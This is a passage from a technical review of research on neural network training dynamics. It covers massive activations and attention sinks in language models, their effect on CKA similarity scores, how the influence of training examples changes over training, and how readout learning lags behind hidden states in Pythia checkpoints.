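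The two studies also chose features differently. Stecher and colleagues looked for features whose firing patterns persisted, and found about 50 among thousands. Nguyen and colleagues followed the largest component, whether or not it persisted. A fair comparison would follow the largest component in Pythia or look for persistent features in a ResNet.

Ge and colleagues found that the most important feature in a language model can change during training. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Pythia-160M has to make the verb agree with "teachers" despite the nearer noun. Three features, all related to the phrase between subject and verb, each contributed most to the correct answer at different points in training. The crosscoder gives each feature a single firing pattern for all checkpoints, so the change was in how much each feature contributed at each checkpoint. This is the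 same kind of change as in the example with the blue and white backgrounds, though it concerns one grammatical task rather than the variance of a whole layer.

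## Do language models have a counterpart to the dominant images?

Transformer language models have a close counterpart. At the first token of a text, and sometimes at a punctuation mark, a few coordinates of the hidden state are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Like the dominant images of a large ResNet, these massive activations appear early in training and persist through many layers. But they occur at much the same tokens in every text, so they could make two checkpoints look more alike than they are, whereas dominant images made checkpoints look less alike because the group kept changing.

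### A few enormous numbers

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted an activation as massive if its magnitude was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. The hidden state is the residual stream after a given layer, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, or channel. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a short text's hidden state were massive. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2.

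The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B were always in the same two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token had them. The activations' values hardly depended on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through the layers. One or two early blocks write the huge values into the residual stream, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward parts are counted separately, the fourth block writes the values and the 62nd cancels them. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these channels, so the huge values pass through nearly unchanged.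 A ResNet's shortcuts can carry a dominant component through a block in the same way.

Trained models depend on these values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on reasoning and comprehension tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead replaced the same activations with their averages over many texts, accuracy stayed at 69%, so the model's performance doesn't depend on these activations carrying information about the text.

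### Attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur at the same tokens as attention sinks. For each token, an attention head in a transformer layer distributes weights over that token and the ones before it, and the weights must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to collect. In that case, most of the weight often goes to the first token, the only one available at every position. The first token also tends to have a small value vector (the vector that a head collects from a token), so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

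Attention sinks form at the first token almost regardless of its content. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had one on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, but none did when the input was a single token repeated many times. Identical tokens get identical hidden states in this model, so every position had massive activations and the attention spread out among them.

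*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports on a model with 160 million parameters trained on texts that all started with an extra token, reserved to serve as an attention sink. The model concentrated its attention on that token across layers and heads, and its loss fell much as it did in a model trained without the token. Gu and colleagues found that sinks arise at least partly because attention weights must add up to 1. Without that requirement, models with up to a billion parameters did not develop sinks.

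### Cheap in the forward pass, useful in the backward pass

Most current language models normalize each token's hidden state before every attention or feed-forward block. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the hidden state *x* by its root mean square and multiplies each channel by a learned gain. Multiplying *x* by 1,000 therefore leaves the block's input almost unchanged, so a large magnitude does little harm in the forward pass.

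It matters much more in the backward pass, when training computes gradients. If *x* is 1,000 times longer, a small change of fixed size turns it by an angle about 1,000 times smaller, so the loss is about 1,000 times less sensitive to that change. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, give the bound

$$\|g_x\|\le\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\|g_y\|$$

where *g*<sub>y</sub> is the gradient just after the normalization and *g*<sub>x</sub> is what it contributes to the gradient before it.

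The first token needs this damping because attention also determines where gradients go. If token *t* gives the first token a weight of *a*<sub>t</sub>, and *g*<sub>t</sub> is the gradient at the head's output for token *t*, the first token's value vector receives the gradient Σ *a*<sub>t</sub>*g*<sub>t</sub>. If 1,000 later tokens each give it half their attention and have the same gradient, it receives 500 times that gradient. In trained models, Chen, Lin and Yao typically found that the first token's gradient was 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

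If massive activations are a response to these large gradients, weakening the gradients in some other way should make the activations smaller. The researchers tested this by multiplying each value vector *v* by ‖*v*‖²/(‖*v*‖² + *C*), where *C* sets the scale. This strongly reduces gradients to tokens with small value vectors, such as the sink. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 to about 6 times the average. The massive activations shrank, but the attention sinks remained.

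The modification also shrinks the value vectors themselves, so the researchers trained another model, changing only the gradients, and got a similar result. This is good evidence for the gradient explanation, at least in the LLaMA-like models they trained.

### Growth across Pythia's checkpoints

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed massive activations in nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each layer and checkpoint, they divided the largest magnitude in the hidden state by the median magnitude and averaged this ratio over ten texts:

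$$r=\frac{\max|h|}{\operatorname{median}|h|}$$

They used the ratio because the smallest models never reach the thresholds of the original definition, although a few of their activations clearly stand out. No model had massive activations at initialization. At the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest.

In most middle layers, the ratio rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and was still rising at the end. In the first few and last few layers, it usually peaked within the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps and then declined. One curve with five parameters fitted both patterns:

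$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\kappa x_t}\log x_t+K,\qquad x_t=\gamma t+t_0$$

Here *t* is the training step. *A* sets the height, *κ* the rate of decline, *γ* the time scale (unrelated to the gain above), *t*<sub>0</sub> the starting offset and *K* the level the curve finally approaches. With *κ* = 0 the curve is a logarithm and never stops rising.

Across 188 layers, the curve accounted for an average of 98.4% of the variation in the ratio (*R*² = 0.984). The average *R*² for each model ranged from 0.93 for the smallest to 0.996 for the one with 1.4 billion parameters. The curve has five free parameters and was fitted to at least 27 checkpoints per layer, so the close fit shows that the growth is smooth and regular but doesn't explain it. The researchers also tried to predict the curve's parameters from a model's architecture, and could predict *K* well (*R*² of 0.85 on layers left out of the fitting)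 but *γ* hardly at all (0.06 at best).

The ratio can also rise while the massive activation shrinks, if the median shrinks faster. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) saw this in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, where they trained a model with 51 million parameters for 40,000 steps. In one layer, the ratio rose steadily to about 400, even though the largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined. They therefore also followed the individual channels.

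### Early winners and a gap that keeps growing

McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia-410M runs with different seeds and listed the three largest channels at the sink token.

| Run | Top three channels |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No channel appears twice. The model has 1,024 channels, and three random sets of three would have no overlap about 97% of the time, so we would expect this result if chance decided which channels grow.

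In the default run, the three channels that ended up on top held the first three ranks from about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training. The top three were also the same for ten unrelated texts. The channel that held fourth place later collapsed.

The ratio of the largest channel to the median had largely settled by about step 10,000, but the gap between the leading channels and the next ones took much longer to develop. McClendon and colleagues measured this gap by sorting the 15 largest channels by magnitude and taking the largest ratio between neighbours. This ratio was close to 1 early in training and reached about 17 at the end. Most of the channels that had once been nearly as large as the leaders had shrunk by then. From step 16,000 to the end, the top three's share of the token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. The researchers could not determine why some large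 channels stayed large and others shrank.

Attention heads that become sinks show a similar permanence. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints each of three models with about a billion active parameters. Once a head had become a sink, it remained one at every later checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 out of 128 heads. Induction heads, which help continue a repeated sequence, were much less stable. Of all the heads in either the first or the final group of induction heads, only about a third were in both. So the fact that sinks persist does not show that the rest of the network has settled.

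### Why the activations stop growing

Weight decay caused the later fall in overall activation scale. McClendon and colleagues took a checkpoint of the 51-million-parameter model near the peak and continued training for 8,000 steps, on the same batches in the same order, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual falling one. The falling rate made the decline larger but was not necessary for it.

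This result concerns the median. The massive activation itself was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling.

The researchers then repeated the run with four strengths of weight decay, *λ*, from 0.05 to 0.4, and a falling learning rate. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower. The peak was roughly proportional to *λ*<sup>−1/2</sup>, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved it. With no decay, the activation did not peak during the run.

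A balance between growth and decay can produce this relationship. Suppose the activation's size *m* is proportional to the length of the weights that write it. Weight decay shrinks those weights by a fraction proportional to *λ* at each step. If the optimizer's updates make them grow by a fraction proportional to *c*/*m*², where *c* is a constant, growth stops when

$$\frac{c}{m^2}=\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{\text{peak}}=\sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

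McClendon and colleagues chose the power of *m* to match their measurements, so the model does not independently predict the square root. But the same assumption implies that, well before the peak, the weights should grow with the square root of time, and they did.

The balance does not explain the decline after the peak. At the standard decay of 0.1, the length of the weights kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The researchers do not know why. They ran these experiments only in the small model, where other activations were still close in size to the massive one, unlike in a fully trained Pythia model.

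Weight decay can affect attention sinks differently from the peaks. In models with about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41%. At a value of 5, the sinks disappeared and the model predicted text much worse. These results need not conflict with the lower peaks, because normalization makes attention depend mainly on a hidden state's direction rather than its length.

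### How close is the parallel?

| | Dominant images in large ResNets | Massive activations in language models |
|---|---|---|
| What is extreme | The activation vectors of a few images | A few channels at one or a few tokens |
| Which inputs | Images with a shared trait, such as a blue background | The first token or a delimiter, in almost any text |
| What differs between seeds | The images | The channels, and sometimes the token's position |
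| When it appears | The first component dominates from about step 30 | Around step 1,000 in Pythia |
| What changes later | Which images are dominant | The size of the activations and their lead over other channels |

The difference between seeds means less for language models than for ResNets, because channel numbers are arbitrary, like the neuron numbers discussed at the start. Channel 357 in one run could do the same job as channel 110 in another, and linear CKA would give the same score either way. When a ResNet's dominant images change from blue backgrounds to white ones, the network is responding to something different, and the score drops. A change in the sink's position, which McClendon and colleagues found can vary between seeds, would also lower the score.

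Both kinds of network can perform well without extreme values if training discourages those values from the start. ResNets trained with a penalty on the first component were at least as accurate as ordinary ones. Chen, Lin and Yao's modified billion-parameter language model performed about as well overall as the unmodified one. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate on the output of attention weakened both the sink and the first token's unusually large hidden state in models with the Pythia-410M architecture. Zeroing the values in a finished model is a different test, because the other weights have already adapted to them.

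Vision transformers are an intermediate case. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in many of them, in fixed channels but at image patches that varied from picture to picture. The values still behaved like constants, so the patches with these activations did not seem to represent a property like background colour.

### Could the first token determine CKA scores?

One extreme token is enough to dominate a representation. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that the largest singular value *σ*<sub>1</sub> of a text's hidden state satisfies

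$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

Here *M* is the squared length of the first token's vector, and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the others align with the first. If *M* is 99 times *R*, a single direction accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, one direction accounted for nearly all of it. This pattern appeared at around step 1,000 in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B. In LLaMA3-8B, removing the update that creates the massive activation also removed the pattern.

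Linear CKA subtracts each channel's mean first, but this does not remove the problem when the rows are individual tokens. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the first of its text and has an activation of 1,000 along one direction. All other activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,000 directions. The variance along the extreme direction is then about 1,000, against 1 in each of the others. If two checkpoints have nothing in common except that first tokens are extreme, their score is about

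$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2+1000}\approx 0.999$$

It would be close to zero without the first tokens, given enough other tokens. A score dominated by first tokens could therefore reach its final value as soon as the massive activations appear, even if everything else kept changing.

Whether this happens depends on how researchers build the matrix. If they use only the last token of each text, the matrix leaves out the first token, although the last one may be a delimiter that also has massive activations. If they average over all tokens, the first token adds nearly the same vector to each text's average, divided by the number of tokens in the text. An activation of 1,000 adds 100 to the average of a ten-token text and 50 to that of a twenty-token text. Subtracting the mean removes this contribution when all the texts have the same length, but when lengths differ, the score partly measures length.

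*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes an obvious case of this problem in two language models, Qwen2 and Phi-3. After averaging over all tokens, almost any two words, even random pairs, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000. A single early token caused this, so the study left out the first position before comparing the models' representations. Cosine similarity is even more vulnerable to this problem than linear CKA because it does not subtract a mean.

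Some of the studies described earlier removed channels rather than the first token. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) tested the effect of channels on cosine similarity by removing the one, three or five that contributed most. It also found that an earlier analysis of word representations was extremely sensitive to such channels. Removing channels keeps every token in the comparison but may discard information about ordinary tokens. All the channels remain if only the first token is removed, but a delimiter may still dominate in models like LLaMA2-7B.

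The influence of first tokens also depends on where activations are measured. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) computes linear CKA over all token positions except padding, which would normally give first tokens a lot of influence. But it measures activations inside the attention and feed-forward parts, not in the residual stream. Normalization gives all token vectors similar lengths at the inputs to those parts, so one token in 1,000 has much less influence there.

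Large language models can also have long runs of similar layers. *CRaSh* (2023) reports clusters of layers with high linear CKA between their sentence representations. Much like the blocks in ResNets, these clusters appeared only above a certain model size. Massive activations could produce the clusters, because the residual stream carries the same extreme values through the middle layers. But layers that each make only small changes would also look similar. Recomputing the heatmaps without the first token and the delimiters would help distinguish between the two explanations.

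Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared each layer's update to the residual stream rather than the stream itself, so massive activations probably distort their Pythia scores less. Only the few layers that write or cancel massive activations should have extreme updates. If the evaluation inputs included first tokens, those layers could have seemed to converge too early. That could distort individual points but would be unlikely to produce the whole trend from early to late layers.

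## Does the influence of training examples also change over training?

A training example that helps a network at one stage of training can hinder it at another. This finding is separate from the one about changing dominant images in large ResNets, because those were test images that the networks never trained on.

### Dominant inputs and influential examples

A dominant datapoint is an evaluation input that stands out when researchers measure a layer, whereas an influential example is a training input whose removal or reweighting would change the network. Nguyen and colleagues' solid-colour images show that an input can strongly activate a layer without having been used in training.

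Dominance and influence can differ even within the training set. Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and outputs *wx* for an input *x*. Minimizing the squared error on the three examples below gives *w* = 2.

| Input | Target | Output | Best weight without this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1.970 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2.030 |

The first example produces by far the largest output, but removing it doesn't change the weight, because the other two also give a weight of 2. Removing either of those two does change the weight, even though their outputs are small.

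An input can also be both. A training image with a blue background might produce large activations and strengthen the network's response to blue.

### What an influence function measures

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the network without it, which takes a whole training run per example. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained network alone. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) traces them to statistics in the 1970s and applies them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The usual formula is

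$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi)=-\nabla\phi(w^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z(w^*)$$

Here *w*\* is the trained weights, *ℓ*<sub>z</sub> is the loss on training example *z*, and *φ* is the quantity being explained, often the loss on a test input. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix describing the curvature of the total loss in every direction. The gradient ∇*ℓ*<sub>z</sub> is the example's push on the weights. Multiplying by *H*<sup>−1</sup> turns this push into a shift in the weights, which is smaller in directions where the loss curves more steeply. Then ∇*φ* turns the shift into a change in *φ*.

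In the small model, let *φ* be the weight. The Hessian is 10² + 1² + 1² = 102, and the second example's gradient is −3, so its influence is 3/102, or 0.029. Removing this example should lower the weight by about 0.029, and the true change is 0.030.

Every term comes from the finished model, so the score doesn't depend on when the network saw the example. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out that two copies of the same text get the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end. That would be correct if training always reached the same minimum regardless of data order, but neural networks have many minima. Their Hessians also often have no inverse, so researchers add a constant to the curvature to make the formula usable.

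### Removing an example from a single step

Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of removing an example from a single training step while leaving all later batches unchanged. Their formula tracks this effect through the rest of training. In a direction with curvature *λ*, each later step multiplies the remaining effect by 1 − *ηλ*, the same factor as in the bowl-shaped valley described earlier. With a learning rate of 0.1, 12% of the effect remains after 20 steps in a direction with curvature 1, while all of it remains in a flat direction.

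Later examples that resemble the removed one add curvature to the loss in the directions in which that example moved the weights. An early text about quantum computing therefore loses more of its influence when many similar texts follow than when few do.

The researchers trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, and averaged the influence of each batch on the final model, adjusting for the learning rate. Influence was very high for a brief period at the start, then low for a long time, and rose gradually towards the end. The earliest examples lost much of their influence as training continued but still ended with more than many later ones.

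A separate experiment supports this pattern. Wang and colleagues chose training batches whose gradients matched those of validation text. Doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as doing it throughout training.

The most influential examples can also change from one checkpoint to another. In one illustrative case, the researchers trained GPT-2 for three epochs and used a copy of one training text, about a military video game, as the test input. After the first epoch, a text about the history of war had more influence on the loss for the copy than the original text did. After the second and third epochs, the original had the most influence.

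### Why would influence change sign?

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) predicts that a training example's influence can peak or change sign when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. The prediction comes from singular learning theory, which covers models in which many weight settings fit the data equally well. The theory describes an idealized learner that assigns a probability to every weight setting. This learner favours a simple region of weights when it has little data, but can switch abruptly to a more complex region that fits better as it gets more data.

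To estimate influence at a checkpoint, the researchers sampled many weight settings near it by running noisy training steps, and recorded the loss on each example. The influence of example *i* on example *j* is −Cov(*ℓ*<sub>i</sub>, *ℓ*<sub>j</sub>), the negative of the covariance of their losses. If the settings that give a low loss on one example also give a low loss on the other, the influence is negative, which means giving the first more weight should lower the loss on the second. This method doesn't need an inverse Hessian, so it also works at checkpoints partway through training.

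During a switch, some of the probability is in the old region and some in the new one. The covariance then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=C_{\text{within}}+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

*C*<sub>within</sub> is the average covariance inside the regions, *π* is the probability of the new region, and *Δ* is the difference in an example's average loss between the two regions. Suppose *C*<sub>within</sub> stays at 0.1, so two examples normally help each other, but the switch lowers the loss on one by 1 and raises the loss on the other by 1. Halfway through the switch, the second part is 0.25 × (−1) and the total is −0.15, so each example now hinders the other. Once the switch is complete, the covariance returns to 0.1.

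Ordinary training follows a single path through the weights, unlike this idealized learner. Lee and colleagues call this difference the main theoretical weakness of their approach, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Dogs, cats and sparrows

The first experiment used a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden neurons. It learned the features of eight living things, such as a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine, over 10,000 epochs. Such a network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

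While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow. Once it had to separate mammals from birds, the same example hindered that learning. The dog example also went from helping the network learn about the cat to hindering it, but this change came later.

The researchers checked this by leaving the dog out for 100 epochs at a time. Leaving it out around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and leaving it out around epoch 6,000 helped the most. Retraining without the dog altogether also produced curves like the estimated ones. The researchers had chosen the sampling settings for the main comparison because those settings matched retraining best, so the match is weaker evidence for the estimator. But the retraining results also show the change of sign, and they don't depend on the estimator.

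When Lee and colleagues recomputed the ordinary influence function during training, with a constant added to the curvature, it changed in similar ways. The score is therefore static partly because it is computed only at the end of training.

### Token influence in language models

Lee and colleagues then measured influence between types of token in Pythia-14M. On average, the influence between opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, was helpful very early in training but soon became harmful, as the model learned to tell opening delimiters from closing ones. Induction heads help predict tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text. The helpful influence between these tokens grew from about step 128 for roughly 30,000 steps and then declined.

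Public checkpoints are too far apart to show when the change was fastest, so the researchers trained another Pythia-14M model and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. Influence among the repeated tokens rose sharply just after the induction heads began to form, while influence among the other tokens did not.

Another experiment tested whether timing matters. The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model for 15,000 steps and, in separate runs, quadrupled the loss on induction tokens during one 500-step window.

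| Start of the window | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming |
| Step 2,000 | Little change in when they formed |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Made them form sooner |

Induction heads formed at around step 7,000 in the unaltered run, and extra weight in the later windows brought this forward to as early as step 5,000. All the runs had the same initial parameters and data order, which isolates the effect of the extra weight. But a single seed can't show how reliable the pattern is, especially since Kwok and colleagues found that tiny changes early in training can lead a network to a different solution. No runs like these tested the change of sign between delimiters.

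An example can therefore have a low score for the finished network because it never mattered or because later examples taught the network the same thing. Methods that add up an example's effects over the whole run can also miss effects that cancel out. If an example lowers a test loss by 0.3 early on and raises it by 0.3 later, its total is zero. That total is correct for the finished network, but it doesn't show how the example affected the network at either stage.

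### Do different stages need different examples?

A study of induction heads suggests that the useful examples can stay much the same during training. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how training examples influenced one attention head rather than the model's loss. They set *φ* in the influence formula to how strongly the head promoted the correct token in synthetic repeated sequences, and used only the head's own weights.

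They retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters to check the estimates. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of those they analysed, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating such examples made the heads form sooner, while removing or duplicating random examples had little effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX or even meaningless strings.

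Chen, Luo and Pan found that the influential examples were spread evenly over the steps they examined. When they replaced the influential examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later intervals, the replacements from every interval tested worked better than random ones. They conclude that the heads form through steady accumulation rather than because of a few special examples at the right moment.

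This is compatible with the timing experiment. Chen, Luo and Pan inserted examples from different dates into the same window, while Lee and colleagues emphasized the same kind of token in different windows. The same examples could be useful throughout while the network's response to them changes. Chen, Luo and Pan also analyzed only the period when the heads form, which for Pythia-14M was steps 1,000 to 1,999, because examples from outside it would add noise. An even spread over those 1,000 steps is therefore little evidence about the other 142,000.

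### How reliable are the estimates?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that common approximations of influence functions often fail. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, then used influence scores to find the examples behind the model's harmful answers. The best of three methods ranked a harmful example first in 7.3% of cases, about as often as random guessing would. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples ranked a harmful one first in 97.7% of cases.

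The researchers assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones, which is reasonable for the group as a whole. After fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, the model gave harmful answers to 0.5% of the test prompts, compared with 90% after training on the mixture. An individual harmful example could still resemble an answer without having caused it.

A better reply is that the approximations are at fault. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through the entire training run. When random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were removed, the predicted losses of a ResNet-9 had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses after retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The method requires a fixed seed and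 a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights. Many standard procedures don't, but researchers can often modify them.

Another problem is that methods that follow an example's effect through training, such as Wang and colleagues' method, usually assume plain SGD, but most large models train with AdamW, a version of Adam. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for AdamW and compares this and the SGD formula with the true effect of removing an example from one step. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

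| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small convolutional network | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.330 | 0.665 |

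Even the better formula did poorly at high learning rates. Its errors also accumulate over the remaining steps, so it is least reliable for examples from early in training. Wang and colleagues found high influence at the start of Pythia's training, where their estimates are most likely to be affected by this error, but their batch-selection experiment gives the finding some independent support.

Lee and colleagues' estimates avoid this accumulation because they use only weights near one checkpoint. They therefore describe only how sensitive the network is to an example at that moment, not how the example affected the finished network. They can also score an example the network has not seen yet, by estimating the effect of introducing it.

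### What would it cost to follow influence throughout training?

Computing exact influence requires one pass back through training for each prediction, and a full pass takes about as much compute as training the network. Following 100 test images at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints would take 2,000 passes. Passes from earlier checkpoints are shorter, so the total would equal about 1,050 full passes.

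Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation required in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by measuring weighted combinations of predictions and estimating the individual influences from them. With the same number of passes, their methods gave better estimates than the alternatives for a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters. Studying a single component takes even less computation. Chen, Luo and Pan needed about 12 GPU-hours to trace one head in Pythia-14M and 384 for one in a model with 7 billion parameters.

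### Measuring both in the same run

No study seems to have tracked both dominant inputs and the influence of training examples in the same run. Nguyen and colleagues followed the dominant images but did not estimate which training images had produced the network's response to them. Chen, Luo and Pan came closest. They measured how training examples affected an internal component, but they tested it on a fixed set of separate inputs and did not look for inputs that dominated a representation.

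Exact influence could connect the two in a ResNet small enough to retrain. For a fixed group of test images with blue backgrounds, *φ* could be the average length of their activation vectors in a layer inside the block. The first principal component would be a poor choice because the method needs *φ* to change smoothly, and this component can jump to a different direction when two components have nearly equal variance. Comparing checkpoints before and after the blue images lose their dominance would show which training images had strengthened the response to blue, and whether those same images later weakened it.

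## What can be read from a partly trained network?

Researchers often study a checkpoint to learn about the network it will become, but some findings carry over better than others. The overall pattern of similarity between layers usually persists through further training, while the inputs that dominate a layer often change. Claims about information, features and circuits fall in between.

### The shape of layer similarity

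In the large ResNets, a block visible after 10 or 20 of 300 epochs was still there at the end. If a similar network has a block at an early checkpoint, it will probably still have it when training ends. But the evidence comes from only four runs, and the block's contents may still change.

The evidence is less direct for language models. In Pythia, massive activations appear around step 1,000 and then persist. These activations alone can make many middle layers look alike.

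### What the network contains and what it answers

A partly trained language model can contain information that its answers do not yet reflect, because the last step from hidden state to answer also has to be learned. The readout, or unembedding matrix, has one row *w*<sub>v</sub> for each token *v* in the vocabulary. The model multiplies its final hidden state *h* by each row to get that token's score, called a logit:

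$$\ell_v=h\cdot w_v$$

Training changes both factors. If *h*′ and *w*′<sub>v</sub> are their values at a later checkpoint, the change in the logit has three parts:

$$h'\cdot w'_v-h\cdot w_v=(h'-h)\cdot w_v+h\cdot(w'_v-w_v)+(h'-h)\cdot(w'_v-w_v)$$

The first part comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. The network's answers alone are not enough to tell the three parts apart.

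*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates the hidden state from the readout with readout swaps, which pass the hidden state from one checkpoint through the readout of another. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B scores "is" higher than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the same hidden state goes through the final checkpoint's readout, the correct "are" scores higher.

They also trained linear probes on the hidden states. A probe learns its own direction from labelled examples, whereas the model can use only the difference between its rows for "are" and "is". Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0.5) after a plural subject and (1, −0.5) after a singular one. If that difference is (−1, 0.5), "are" scores 0.75 below "is" for the plural and 1.25 below it for the singular, so the model always answers "is". A probe that uses only the second number is always right. Once training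 has changed the difference to (0, 1), the model also answers correctly from the same hidden states.

Something similar happened in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a probe for the subject's number was almost perfect, while the model's own answers were at chance. Answers from the best readout at other intermediate checkpoints were also at chance. Probes given only the prompt's words, or random numbers in place of the hidden states, stayed near chance too.

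On ordinary text, early readouts also lagged behind the hidden states. Applying the readout from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats, and applying it to those from step 512 lowered the loss by 0.15 nats. Later readouts still lowered the loss after the researchers rotated them to match the earlier ones as closely as possible.

The keys example is more fragile. Across all such sentences, the final readout raised accuracy at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%, but after the same kind of rotation, accuracy was only 56.6%. The gain therefore depends on how the final readout is oriented relative to the early hidden states, not just on how it arranges words relative to one another. The probes are better evidence that the information was already there.

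### When the readout reorganizes

To find when the readout changes most, He and colleagues fitted one sparse dictionary to its rows at 32 checkpoints, much as a crosscoder does with activations. They combined six measures of change, such as how far the dictionary's directions turned. In three Pythia models, the combined score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The peak was clearer than expected if the six measures peaked at unrelated times (*p* = 0.005 in two models and 0.04 in the largest). In OLMo-2-7B, the peak came at 1% to 3% of the main training phase but did not clearly exceed chance (*p* = 0.12).

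The rows also became organized by meaning around this time. In Pythia-160M, probes on the rows tested for 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals. Their median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were recognizable by step 1,000.

Many abilities seem to appear in the same period. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested subject–verb agreement in ten Pythia-410M runs with different seeds. At step 512, every run got less than 2% of the sentence pairs right because the models always favoured singular verbs. By step 2,000, the median accuracy was 96.9%. Part of that jump may have come from the readout. This is less of a concern for the features that Ge and colleagues saw forming around step 1,000, because they measured those features in the activations of a middle layer.

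He and colleagues then trained small models with 31 million parameters to test whether the readout's own learning rate affects the timing. The runs in the table had the same initial weights and data order and differed only in that rate.

| Readout's learning rate | Median step at which readout features peak | Gap between probe and answers closes by |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the standard rate | 128 | Step 2,048 |
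| Standard | 64 | Step 1,024 |
| Four times the standard rate | 32 | Step 1,024 |

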